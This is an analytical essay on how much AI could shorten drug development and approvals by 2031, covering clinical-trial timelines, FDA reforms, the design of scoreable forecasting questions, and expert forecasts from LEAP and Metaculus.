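OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026), a policy paper, puts the path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years, including a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, calculated that median from 405 drugs the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. The 8.3 years run from the first study in people to FDA approval, so they include the agency's review. That leaves about 4 to 7 years for choosing a target, designing a molecule and testing it in cells and animals.

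If AI did all of that early work instantly, the path would take 8.3 years instead of 12 to 15, a speedup of 1.4 to 1.8 times. Some companies have already achieved part of this gain. OpenAI notes that Insilico took an AI-designed drug into Phase I in under 30 months. If every company did the same and trials took as long as they do now, the path would take about 10.8 years, a speedup of 1.1 to 1.4 times.

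The trade group BIO gives a longer average of 10.5 years from Phase I to approval. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* breaks this down into 2.3 years for Phase I, 3.6 for Phase II, 3.3 for Phase III and 1.3 for review. The two samples differ, and a few drugs that take more than 20 years pull the average above the median.

Trials aren't getting faster overall. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), by an IQVIA executive, reports that clinical development took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) had put the 2024 figure at 9.3 years. These estimates can change by several months between editions, but even the higher 2024 figure implies a rise. Roland finds no effect of AI on the industry's overall speed so far.

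### What sets the pace of a trial

| Part of the path | What mainly sets the pace | How AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Finding patients | Money and staff | Search medical records for suitable patients |
| Waiting for the disease to respond | Biology | Find an earlier marker of benefit |
| Safety follow-up | Biology and rules | Notice warning signs sooner |
| Gaps between phases | Money and companies' decisions | Prepare plans and documents in advance |
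| Manufacturing | Rules and money | Improve production methods |
| Regulator's review | Rules | Find gaps in an application before submission |

Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Software can find suitable people in medical records, but hospital staff still have to explain the trial, obtain consent and see each patient. Smaller trials aren't necessarily faster. Brown and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases took 1.5 years longer than others after allowing for other factors, possibly because suitable patients are hard to find.

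AI could also help companies run trials in the patients most likely to benefit. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that cancer drugs developed for selected patients spent a median of 58.8 months in trials, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. This may be partly because companies choose this approach for drugs that work unusually well. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools for designing and running trials could cut clinical timelines by more than 20%. A 20% cut would reduce 8.3 years to about 6.6.

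The wait for a disease to respond is harder to shorten. Psoriasis patients on zasocitinib had clear skin within 16 weeks, but the Phase III trial of rentosertib monitors each patient's lungs for a year. A larger trial might finish earlier because it can detect a smaller difference, but it still has to last until the drug begins to help.

Safety follow-up has a similar limit. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Drug developers can pay to enroll more patients, but they still have to follow them for at least three years to detect a side effect that takes three years to appear.

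The gaps between trials look easier to shorten. In IQVIA's 2025 report, they added 17 months to a typical drug's development, down from 32 months in 2022. The IQVIA Institute reports that they have since grown by three months. Some of this time is avoidable delay in paperwork and planning. The rest comes from companies waiting for Phase II results so that they don't pay for a Phase III trial of a drug that doesn't work.

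Manufacturing can delay even the first trial. Jake Becraft, who runs the biotech company Strand Therapeutics, told Fierce Biotech (*‘A concerted industry-government effort’*) that his company spent more than $20 million to reach its first trial. He blames rules that hold a drug for a few dozen volunteers to almost the same standards as one ready for sale, and says that small projects wait in line for expensive production suites. He would benefit from looser rules, but he may still be right about the costs.

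Review is now one of the shorter stages. The FDA's average review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, according to OpenAI, so eliminating review entirely would shorten the 8.3-year path to approval only to about 7.5 years. Brown and colleagues found that drugs needing more than one round of review took 1.8 years longer to develop, so software that helps companies submit complete applications and avoid a rejection could save more time than faster review.

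### The calendar to 2031

Epoch AI points out that drugs approved by 2030 will come from those already in research and development. Development times support the stronger claim that most drugs approved by 2031 are already in human trials. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) examined 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022. More than half had used at least one programme that speeds up development. For these drugs, the median time from the application for human testing to approval was 7.0 years, and a quarter took 4.8 years or less.

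| Pace of development | Time from first trial to approval | Latest start for approval by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 10.5 years | Mid-2021 |
| Median in Brown and colleagues | 8.3 years | September 2023 |
| Median with an expedited programme | 7.0 years | End of 2024 |
| Fastest quarter with an expedited programme | 4.8 years or less | March 2027 |
| Osimertinib, the fastest drug of 2010–2020 | 2.7 years | April 2029 |

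Suppose 1,000 candidates enter Phase I on the first day of 2027. At the usual success rate, about 79 would eventually win approval. The fastest quarter of the expedited drugs make up about 14% of all approvals in Wong's sample, so about 11 of the 79 would reach patients by the end of 2031. A few others might also do so without an expedited programme. Even if AI doubled the success rate, fewer than about 30 of the 1,000 would reach patients by then.

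Candidates already in trials have more time to spare. To be approved within the five-year forecast at the industry's average pace, a drug needs to enter Phase III by about May 2027 and reach the regulator by September 2030. Nine start-up drugs in *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* took a median of 4.2 years from the start of Phase III to approval. At that pace, the Phase III deadline would be October 2027. Rentosertib's main results are due in October 2029, leaving about two years for its application and review.

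On a loose definition of AI's contribution, Mprosevir has already proved Epoch's doubts about AI-aided drugs by 2030 wrong. But one or two early approvals don't shorten the path to approval for the many more drugs that AI might design from 2027 onwards.

### The exceptions

COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that development can go much faster. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* used European approval data and found that the BioNTech/Pfizer and Janssen vaccines each took eight months, compared with a median of 7.3 years for infectious-disease medicines. That is an 11-fold speed-up, about what Amodei expects for biology as a whole.

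Money made much of this possible. Companies overlapped their trial phases and began large-scale production before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and governments carried much of the financial risk. Regulators used emergency rules and examined data as they arrived. Scientists had also studied related coronaviruses and mRNA vaccines for years, so a lot of the work was done before the eight months began.

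The last condition was the high rate of infection. Suppose a trial gives a placebo to 15,000 people and needs 150 of them to fall ill. If 0.5% of them catch the disease each month, the trial reaches 150 cases in two months. If 0.5% catch it each year, the same trial takes two years, regardless of its budget.

Mprosevir's developers had similar advantages. They tested it against an illness that usually ends within weeks, and China's regulator approved it conditionally. Its three and a half years from candidate to completed trials are therefore a poor guide to how long a dementia drug would take.

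Accelerated approval is a more general shortcut. It lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease because of an early marker that probably predicts benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, while the company continues to study whether patients live longer or feel better. Brown and colleagues estimate that it cuts development by 3.0 years (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5). But drugs with impressive early results are more likely to qualify, so accelerated approval probably didn't cause the whole difference. Osimertinib, a lung-cancer drug, received accelerated approval 984 days after it entered trials, then full approval 16 months later.

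Experience with a disease can help too. Elexacaftor, part of Vertex's fourth approved treatment for cystic fibrosis, took 1,043 days without accelerated approval, while each of the first three treatments had taken more than 2,000. By then Vertex knew the disease and what the FDA wanted to see. AI could save years if it prepared drug companies equally well for their first drug in a disease, but much of what Vertex knew came from its earlier trials.

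### What chronic diseases could copy

Companies could overlap trial phases for chronic diseases as they did for COVID vaccines, but this would be expensive. At the usual Phase II pass rate of 29%, a company that always started Phase III without waiting for Phase II results would start about 3.4 times as many Phase III trials. Governments paid to take such risks during the pandemic, but they are less likely to do so for a new arthritis drug unless AI becomes good enough at predicting which drugs will pass.

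An early marker would help more, and some chronic diseases already have one. Regulators accept lower LDL cholesterol as evidence for a heart drug, so its developer can seek approval without waiting to see whether the drug prevents heart attacks. For many other diseases, nobody has found a reliable enough marker. Early brain scans misled Recursion about REC-994, for example. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it removed the protein amyloid from the brain. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024, before the required follow-up trial had finished.

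AI might find better markers by comparing early scans and blood tests with what happened to patients years later. But regulators would want evidence from completed trials that drugs which improve a marker also improve health before they trusted it. Existing trial data could provide some of this evidence, mainly for diseases that already have effective drugs.

The benefits of the FDA's expedited programmes have also been uneven. In Wong and colleagues' data, drugs in these programmes were clearly faster both to application and to approval in only one named disease area, cancer and blood diseases. Expedited drugs for heart disease and diabetes took longer than others, but there were only eight of them and the difference could easily be due to chance.

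A quicker way for AI to help people with chronic diseases may be to find new uses for old drugs. OpenAI describes a patient with a rare food allergy who could suddenly eat wheat while taking dupilumab, an approved eczema drug. When a researcher gave GPT-5 Pro an anonymised version of the case that left out this unpublished finding, the model ranked dupilumab first among possible treatments. Doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, so patients needn't wait for the usual trials. But a handful of patients improving, without a comparison group, is weak evidence that a drug works. New uses also don't increase the number of novel drugs.

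### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, the FDA launched a priority voucher that promised a review in one or two months instead of 10 to 12. The first approval went to Augmentin XR in December (Becker's Hospital Review, *5 updates on FDA's expedited drug review activity*). The FDA had first approved this antibiotic in 2002. By March 2026, the agency had approved four products within the promised two months and rejected one (BioSpace, *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*).

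By November, 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers had won approval. BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* relayed a Reuters report, based on six anonymous sources, that the FDA had shelved the programme. The agency says it is still working on the programme, though it has awarded no new vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May. Critics in Congress and the industry complained that political appointees were choosing drugs in secret. The vouchers made reviews much faster, but ten months is only about a tenth of the median path through trials.

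BioSpace's *HHS debuts ‘unprecedented’ initiative to ‘restore American leadership’ in clinical trials* reports that in February 2026 the FDA also cut its requirement from two main trials to one, with supporting evidence. This saves money and leaves more patients for other trials, but it saves little time where companies already ran the two trials in parallel.

In April 2025, the FDA announced that it would phase out required animal tests for antibody drugs and some other therapies, in favour of AI models and lab-grown human tissue. There are no public figures yet for the time saved. Any saving would come before Phase I trials, and even eliminating all the work before that point would have a limited effect on the total time to approval.

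In June 2026, US health agencies announced Operation TrialBlazer, which aims to cut 6 to 12 months from early trials, according to Fierce Biotech's *Federal health agencies unveil plan to speed up phase 1 clinical trials*. Under its proposed pilot, expert institutions would help companies prepare their applications to begin human trials, and the FDA would comment on each part as it arrived. By November, the acting FDA commissioner had reported strong interest in the pilot (RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*), but that doesn't show that the pilot saves time.

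The American reforms are partly a response to China and Australia. Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* describes a Chinese fast track that reviews eligible trial applications in 30 working days, down from 60. In Australia, companies can give a drug to the first volunteer within five or six weeks, without a regulator first reviewing the study data. China's reform saves about six weeks, or little more than 1% of the median path.

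Faster enrolment in China could matter much more. The FDA says that Chinese sites can enrol patients two to three times as fast as American ones, partly because more patients there haven't yet had other treatments. At that pace, enrolment that now takes 16.3 months would take five to eight. China accounted for 39% of the trials registered worldwide in 2024, so today's timelines already include some of this gain.

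In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI made four policy proposals: make medical data easier to share, give researchers access to advanced AI, build more laboratory and trial capacity, and train more people to use AI. None would change the approval rules. OpenAI identifies clinical trials as the main bottleneck, and more trial capacity and shared records could help with enrolment. But two of the proposals would also increase demand for OpenAI's products, and the company doesn't estimate how many months any of the four would save.

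### Speed and safety

The strongest reason for reform is that delay harms patients too, though less visibly than a dangerous drug does. If a treatment would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, each unnecessary year of testing leads to 5,000 preventable deaths. Delay is also expensive. Brown and colleagues note that companies have paid $100 million or more for the right to a review about four months faster, which comes to nearly $1 million a day.

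Clinical trials delay the approval of good drugs, but they also screen out bad ones. About 42% of drugs that enter Phase III fail there, mostly after encouraging results in Phase II. If regulators approved drugs straight after Phase II, roughly four in ten of those drugs would probably have failed Phase III.

Relying on one main trial instead of two raises the risk of approving a drug that doesn't work. At the usual statistical standard, such a drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in a single trial, compared with about 1 in 1,600 in two independent trials. The supporting evidence that the FDA asks for should reduce the extra risk, but by how much depends on its quality.

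Accelerated approval delays part of the testing until after sales begin. That can be reasonable for someone with a fatal cancer and no other treatment, but it is harder to justify for a healthy person who may take a pill for 30 years. Wong and colleagues therefore stress that companies must complete and report the promised follow-up studies on time. If AI greatly increased the number of drugs approved early, companies would have to find patients for many more of these studies at once.

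### What a shorter path would add by 2031

Clinical development took ten years in 2025, and under optimistic assumptions it could fall to 5.5. Eliminating the gaps between trials would save about 20 months. Enrolling patients twice as fast in all three phases would save about 24 more, if the 16.3-month enrollment time applied to each phase. Cutting a 12-month review to two months would save another ten. A drug that entered Phase I at the start of 2027 would then win approval in mid-2032.

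If AI also did all the work before trials instantly, the whole path would be about 2.5 to 3 times shorter. That would be a very large change, but well short of tenfold, and companies and regulators would have to make all these improvements at the same time.

Shortening the path raises the number of approvals only temporarily. If every drug arrived a year sooner, the United States would gain about one extra year of approvals, or 50 drugs, during the transition. Spread over five years, that would be ten more approvals a year, which forecasters could easily mistake for the start of accelerating growth. Once the path stopped getting shorter, approvals would return to their old rate.

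A lasting gain could come from what companies learn in trials. Becraft argues that early results in people attract investment and build experience, which helps the next drug, much as Vertex's earlier trials helped elexacaftor. If full results came back in 5.5 years instead of ten, companies could use them to choose better targets much sooner. Even then, a drug that entered trials in 2027 would not return full results until after 2031.

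## How forecasters test the claim and what they predict

Forecasters replace the claim that AI will deliver 25 years of science in five with questions that have definite answers, because nobody can count years of science. Each question needs a quantity, a data source, a date and a threshold, chosen so that people who disagree about AI will later agree on what happened.

### Writing a question that can be scored

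For medicines, Weil's claim could become the question "Will the FDA's drug centre approve at least 250 novel drugs in 2031, according to its public list?" The threshold is five times the 50 approved in a typical year. Forecasters answer with a probability, and researchers can grade it with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A lower score is better. Somebody who said 8% would score 0.006 if the answer was no and 0.85 if it was yes. Somebody who said 60% would score 0.36 for a no and 0.16 for a yes. One question can't show who is the better forecaster, so researchers average the scores over many questions.

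This question can't detect super-exponential growth, because a one-off speed-up could also produce 250 drugs. To detect a rising growth rate, a forecaster has to compare growth in two successive periods:

> Let A, B and C be the numbers of novel drugs that the FDA's drug centre approves in 2026–27, 2028–29 and 2030–31, according to its annual lists. Will B be greater than A, and will C/B be at least 1.5 times B/A?

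If A were 100 and B were 110, C would have to be at least 182. The invented paths from the start, with 2026 as the base year of 50 drugs, give these answers:

| Path | A | B | C | C/B divided by B/A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 10% growth | 105 | 127 | 154 | 1.0 | No |
| Growth of 10, 20, 40, 80, then 160% | 105 | 158 | 599 | 2.5 | Yes |
| One-off fivefold speed-up in 2027 | 300 | 500 | 500 | 0.6 | No |

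Weil's speed-up would therefore get a yes to the first question and a no to the second, so a forecaster needs both. The second question can also mislead, because if the fivefold speed-up came in 2030, C would jump and could produce a false yes. Only the counts for 2032 and 2033 would show that growth had stopped.

The same test works for materials, with a different count:

> Let A, B and C be the numbers of chemical compositions in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database at the end of 2033 whose first experimental structure appeared in a journal in 2026–27, 2028–29 and 2030–31. Will B be greater than A, and will C/B be at least 1.5 times B/A?

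Counting compositions excludes repeat measurements of a known compound, and counting only experimental structures excludes predicted ones. The two-year wait gives the database's editors time to add recently reported structures. The count could still be too high if laboratories mistook known disordered materials for new ones, so the question setter might need experts to check a random sample.

Neither question mentions AI, so a yes would show that growth had accelerated but not why. Questions that do mention AI need to define its role, and two forecasters who expect the same drugs to reach the market could give very different answers under different definitions. Mantic's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA* counts a drug only if AI designed the molecule. It excludes drugs for which AI only chose the target, and drugs from existing chemical libraries where AI had no part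 in generating the molecule. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses a much broader definition. It counts a drug if its company reports at least one significant use of AI in discovering it, and leaves doubtful cases to a majority of at least five outside specialists. It also describes its question as covering AI methods available after 2022, which might exclude zasocitinib because Nimbus identified it in 2020.

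### How chance hides a rising rate

Drug approvals are a noisy measure. If each approval is independent of the others, the yearly count varies by about the square root of its average. For an average of 50 that is about 7, so roughly two years in three would have between 43 and 57 approvals even if the average stayed the same. The difference between two years' counts varies by about 10. IntuitionLabs' *AI in pharma* gives 50 approvals for 2024, so the fall to 46 in 2025 was well within that variation. A rise at least as large as the one so far in 2026 would happen by chance about one time in seven.

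A few years of modest growth can't separate a steady rate from a rising one. Both of these invented paths start at 50 and end at 100:

| Year | Growth of 5, 10, 15, 20, then 25% | Steady growth of 14.8% | Typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 57 | 8 |
| 2 | 58 | 66 | 8 |
| 3 | 66 | 76 | 9 |
| 4 | 80 | 87 | 9 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Although the growth rate on the first path increases fivefold, the paths are never more than about 10 drugs apart, which is only slightly more than a single year's count would typically vary by chance.

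The sample question uses two-year totals of approvals to reduce noise, and its threshold of 1.5 limits false alarms. If the true average stayed at 50, C/B would reach 1.5 times B/A by luck about 5% of the time, and a lower threshold would be reached by luck more often. But a threshold of 1.5 also makes the test insensitive to mild acceleration. It would detect the path on which growth rises from 10% to 160% almost every time, but the path on which it rises from 5% to 25% only about one time in twelve. A no would be strong evidence against a dramatic acceleration in approvals but very weak evidence against a mild one.

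Real counts also vary more than this calculation assumes. Chance alone would produce a count as low as 2016's 22 approvals less than once in a thousand years, so other causes must add to the variation. If the true variation is 50% larger than assumed, chance would push the ratio past 1.5 about one time in seven. Requiring B to exceed A removes most of these false alarms, because a misleadingly high ratio usually comes from an unusually low B.

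Chance matters much less for large counts. A yearly total of 17,000 crystal structures would vary by chance by only about 130, or less than 1%. The swings in the main inorganic database have been far larger, so they probably reflect how the editors work and what journals publish. Counting by publication date would remove part of that variation. Forecasters could therefore detect a rising rate in materials, or in early drug development, years before they could detect it in drug approvals.

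### What LEAP's panel expects from AI-discovered drugs

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the largest recent attempt to collect scoreable forecasts about AI and science. For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the science wave of the survey.

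The institute asked what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them. "Recently approved" means approved in the year in question or the year before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives these median forecasts:

| Year | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | Similar to experts | Similar to experts |
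| 2030 | 5% | Similar to experts | Similar to experts |
| 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |

The experts disagreed widely about the 2040 share. A quarter of them forecast 10% or less, and another quarter forecast 50% or more. The typical expert was also unsure, giving a one-in-four chance that the share would be below 10% and the same chance that it would be above 43%.

Forecasters with high estimates expected AI to speed up the cycle of designing, making and testing molecules, and perhaps to shorten trials through simulation. They cited the high Phase I pass rates of AI-discovered drugs and expected nearly every drug company to use AI by 2040. Some pointed out that a few drugs earn much of the industry's revenue, so one best-selling AI-discovered drug could raise AI's share of that revenue a lot. Others hoped for deregulation.

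Forecasters with low estimates replied that the path through trials takes over ten years, and that the early advantage of AI drugs had disappeared in Phase II. They thought drug companies would adopt new methods slowly, and that AI might mainly produce treatments for rare diseases, which would add little to total sales. Several worried about disruption at the FDA. One noted that no AI-discovered drug appeared to have reached Phase III. That argument weakened when rentosertib entered Phase III in September 2026. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had not yet approved any AI-discovered drug.

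Drugs were one of the few subjects on which superforecasters expected more from AI than the experts did. Part of the gap may come from the definition, because if nearly every company uses AI by 2040 and one significant use is enough to count, the share could approach 100% without any improvement in medicine. The experts also had no special authority on drugs: 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked on policy at think tanks. The institute's label of "expert" is therefore not a reason to give their 2040 forecasts more weight than the superforecasters'.

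AI's share of drug sales could also rise without any increase in the number of new drugs. If the FDA approved 50 drugs a year throughout, and the share of their sales from drugs discovered with AI rose from 5% to 45%, companies would have changed how they discover drugs, but patients would get no more new ones than before.

The 2030 forecast is small in dollar terms. Murphy and colleagues gave panelists estimates that a new drug earns an average of $600 million in its third year, and that sales in the first three years are 20%, 41% and 52% of their eventual peak. By these figures, an average drug earns about $230 million in its first year and $470 million in its second. Two years' worth of approvals, at 50 a year, would earn about $35 billion. Five percent of that is about $1.8 billion, which one very successful drug or four average ones could supply. The panel could therefore be right about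 2030 even if the number of approvals didn't change noticeably.

One of LEAP's other science forecasts does imply a rising growth rate, but it is about the share of papers that mention AI. In 2022, about 2% of papers in materials science and 3% in physics and medicine mentioned AI methods in their abstracts. The experts expected roughly 30% by 2030. A tenfold rise in eight years means growth of about 33% a year, five times the average rate between 1985 and 2022. Some of that acceleration had already happened, since much of the earlier growth came after 2015. But a paper that mentions AI in its abstract may not report a discovery, and some panelists thought AI would become so ordinary that researchers would stop mentioning it.

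### The dispute over 23%

For LEAP's most quoted result, the institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose the "rapid" scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. In that scenario, AI shortens years of research to months or less and creates technologies such as materials that revolutionise energy storage or cancer cures tailored to a patient. The average expert answered 23%, but the first version of Murphy and colleagues' paper described this as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, which is a different quantity.

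An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win, so a predicted vote share is different from a probability. In LEAP, the probability implied by a forecaster's answer depends on how they expect the panel to answer. Suppose the forecaster expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 5% to choose it if progress isn't rapid. A predicted share of 23% then implies a 21% probability of rapid progress. If the forecaster instead expects 20% to choose "rapid" even when progress isn't rapid, the same answer implies a probability of 4%.

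Readers raised this objection in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its wording. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one, which leaves about 49% for the moderate scenario. The corrected wording still doesn't show what the panelists believed, because some may have misread the question and given their own probability. The institute did have a good reason to ask about a future vote, since that forecast can be scored in 2030, whereas scoring a forecast of "rapid" progress would require somebody to decide what counts as rapid. It would have been better to ask panelists for both their own probability and the expected vote.

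The 23%, even if reliable, is a forecast of what AI will be capable of, not of what products will be available. Panelists are instructed to set aside regulation and slow adoption, so the rapid scenario could come true in 2030 while new cancer treatments were still awaiting trials.

Parts of the slow scenario also look outdated. It describes a 2030 in which AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, and OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release already goes beyond that. But the scenario covers laboratory breakthroughs, household robots and self-driving cars too, so progress in mathematics alone wouldn't settle how the panel should vote.

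### Health and growth if progress is rapid

In a 2026 wave, conducted between 16 June and 7 July, the institute used the scenarios in a more informative way. It asked panelists what would happen later if AI progress by 2030 turned out to be slow, and what would happen if it turned out to be rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's answers:

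| Outcome | Recent level | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly GDP growth in advanced economies in 2050 | About 2% | – | 5% |

The difference in deaths is more than a million a year, but the pace is modest compared with Amodei's forecast. A fall from 2.5 million deaths to 0.5 million over 27 years is a decline of about 6% a year. Many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would reduce these deaths much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep existing treatments from reaching people. Others thought AI could reduce the poverty itself.

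The life-expectancy forecast is even further from a compressed century. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. Under rapid progress, the median expert expects it to rise by another 16 in the 77 years to 2100. That is about a quarter more than the earlier gain and far from the doubled lifespan in Amodei's forecast. Part of the earlier gain came from saving children and young adults, which adds more years per life saved, so matching that gain would now take much more medical progress than achieving it did. Even so, most of these experts evidently don't think rapid AI progress by 2030 would soon transform how long people live.

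The growth forecast implies that annual growth will rise from 2% to 5% over about 25 years. That is an average increase of little more than a tenth of a percentage point a year, too small for economists to distinguish from ordinary booms and recessions by 2031. The median expert also gave a 10% chance of much faster growth, reaching at least 10% in 2050.

### How well forecasters have done so far

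LEAP's experts probably expect too little from AI itself. In a survey that ended on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon reached the 2030 figure, solving 33% of one recent set of problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

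That example is weaker than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved a different one, so AI systems together had already solved three. Still, the miss fits a pattern, since the institute had earlier found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other AI tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

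AI has probably outpaced forecasts in advanced mathematics too. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected that by 2030 AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the test's hardest tier by September 2026.

These misses justify raising forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but they are weaker evidence about medicines. An AI company can retry a benchmark as soon as it has a better model, while a drug developer has to wait for trial results from patients. LEAP's forecasters could therefore be far too cautious about AI capabilities but roughly right about drug approvals.

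Even in mathematics, acceptance can lag behind discovery. LEAP's experts put a 10% chance on AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge says he and Claude have proved, is one of them. But LEAP will count a solution only after credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. If the institute makes no statement before that wait ends, LEAP will record a "no" for 2027 even if the proof is correct.

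AI systems might one day forecast science better than people, but they struggle to anticipate novel work. Ai2, an American research institute, used AI to simulate 12 months of AI research. The system chose plausible teams and earlier papers to build on, but the research it invented was less novel and less varied than what people produced. A forecaster who relied on such a simulation would probably miss the surprising discoveries that could change the pace of progress.

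### Questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has questions about drugs and materials that don't depend on a definition of AI. In Barnett's *How many drugs will be approved by the FDA in 2035?*, the combined median of 18 forecasters around 2024–25 was 58 approvals, which implies growth of about 2% a year from the recent average of 47. They gave a one-in-four chance of more than 102 approvals, which would require about 8% a year, and a 2% chance of more than 1,000. Eighteen people are too few for these forecasts to be strong evidence, and the forecasts came before most of the events of 2026. The spread is still informative because it shows that the forecasters expected slow growth but didn't rule out extraordinary growth.

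For materials, Metaculus forecasters in mid-2026 gave a 1% chance that a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure would be in commercial use before 2030. Their central estimate for when one would first be achieved was November 2051. These forecasts suggest that forecasters don't expect AI to deliver such a superconductor within five years, but they don't cover how many ordinary compounds laboratories will make.

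Metaculus (2023) also used a helpful format called a conditional pair. It asked for the chance of a commercial room-temperature superconductor by 2025 if somebody had replicated one by then, and separately for the chance if nobody had. The difference between the two answers shows how much a forecaster thinks replication matters. But only one of the two forecasts can be scored. Nobody replicated such a superconductor, so the forecasts that assumed a replication can't be checked.

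### A forecast by conditions

Forecasters can also use conditional questions to break the claim into parts. A surge of new medicines by 2031 might require AI capable of expert research, a feedback loop strong enough to keep progress accelerating, enough laboratories and trial sites, a higher success rate in trials, and shorter trials.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of these five conditions a 60% chance (an invented figure). If the conditions are independent, the chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If they always occur together or not at all, it is 60%. The result depends heavily on how the conditions are connected, even when the forecaster's estimate for each one stays the same.

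The five conditions are probably correlated to some extent. Very capable AI would make a feedback loop more likely, attract money for laboratories and help scientists choose better targets. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each condition has a 90% chance in the fast case and a 30% chance in the slow case. Each condition then has a 60% chance on average, but the chance of all five is about 30%, nearly four times what it would be if the conditions were independent.

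Success at one stage could also make the next condition less likely to be met. For example, a large increase in good candidates would worsen a shortage of trial sites.

A better method is to ask about each condition on the assumption that all the earlier ones have been met:

| Question | Invented answer | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be able to do expert research by the end of 2028? | 60% | 60% |
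| If so, will its progress keep speeding up? | 70% | 42% |
| If so, will there be enough laboratories and trial sites? | 75% | 32% |
| If so, will drugs succeed more often in trials? | 80% | 25% |
| If so, will trials become short enough for a surge by 2031? | 85% | 21% |

Each phrase in the table would need a source and a threshold before anyone could score it. "Enough trial sites", for example, could mean that twice as many Phase II trials start in 2029 as in 2026.

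A forecaster should also ask what happens if a condition isn't met, to check that their estimates are consistent. Suppose someone gives capable AI a 60% chance and puts the chance of higher success rates at 70% with it and 10% without it. The overall chance of higher success rates is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10%, or 46%. If the same person had earlier put the overall chance at 30%, at least one of the estimates has to change.

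Even if the conditions are connected, the chance that all of them hold can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. If a forecaster concluded from how long clinical trials take that sufficiently short trials had only a 5% chance by 2031, a surge that required them would have at most a 5% chance, however capable AI became.

Splitting a forecast into conditions can also make it too low, because every extra condition lowers the combined probability, even if the condition turns out to be unnecessary. Candidates already in late-stage trials, for example, don't need a feedback loop in AI research. A surge in confirmed materials needs neither of the last two conditions, although a surge in materials on sale would need faster scale-up and testing instead. The forecaster should therefore also estimate the chances of the main alternative routes and add them, without counting the same future twice.

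### Early signs that should change the forecast

An early sign is useful if it is much more likely when the condition holds than when it doesn't. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds of the condition by this ratio gives the new odds.

Take somebody who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has raised the Phase II success rate from 29% to 45%, and who otherwise expects no change:

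| New evidence | Revised chance |
|---|---|
| Rentosertib passes Phase III | 36% |
| 9 of 20 AI-discovered drugs pass Phase II | 57% |
| 45 of 100 AI-discovered drugs pass Phase II | 99% |

The first row uses an assumed 75% chance that a drug like rentosertib would pass Phase III if AI had improved drug discovery, compared with the usual 58%. A pass would barely change the forecast, because ordinary drugs often pass too. The larger samples would be much stronger evidence, as long as the AI drugs didn't have easier targets than the others.

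Other conditions have their own signs:

| Condition | Early sign that should raise the forecast | Sign that should count for little |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI | Agents complete open-ended projects that independent experts accept | Another high score on a benchmark |
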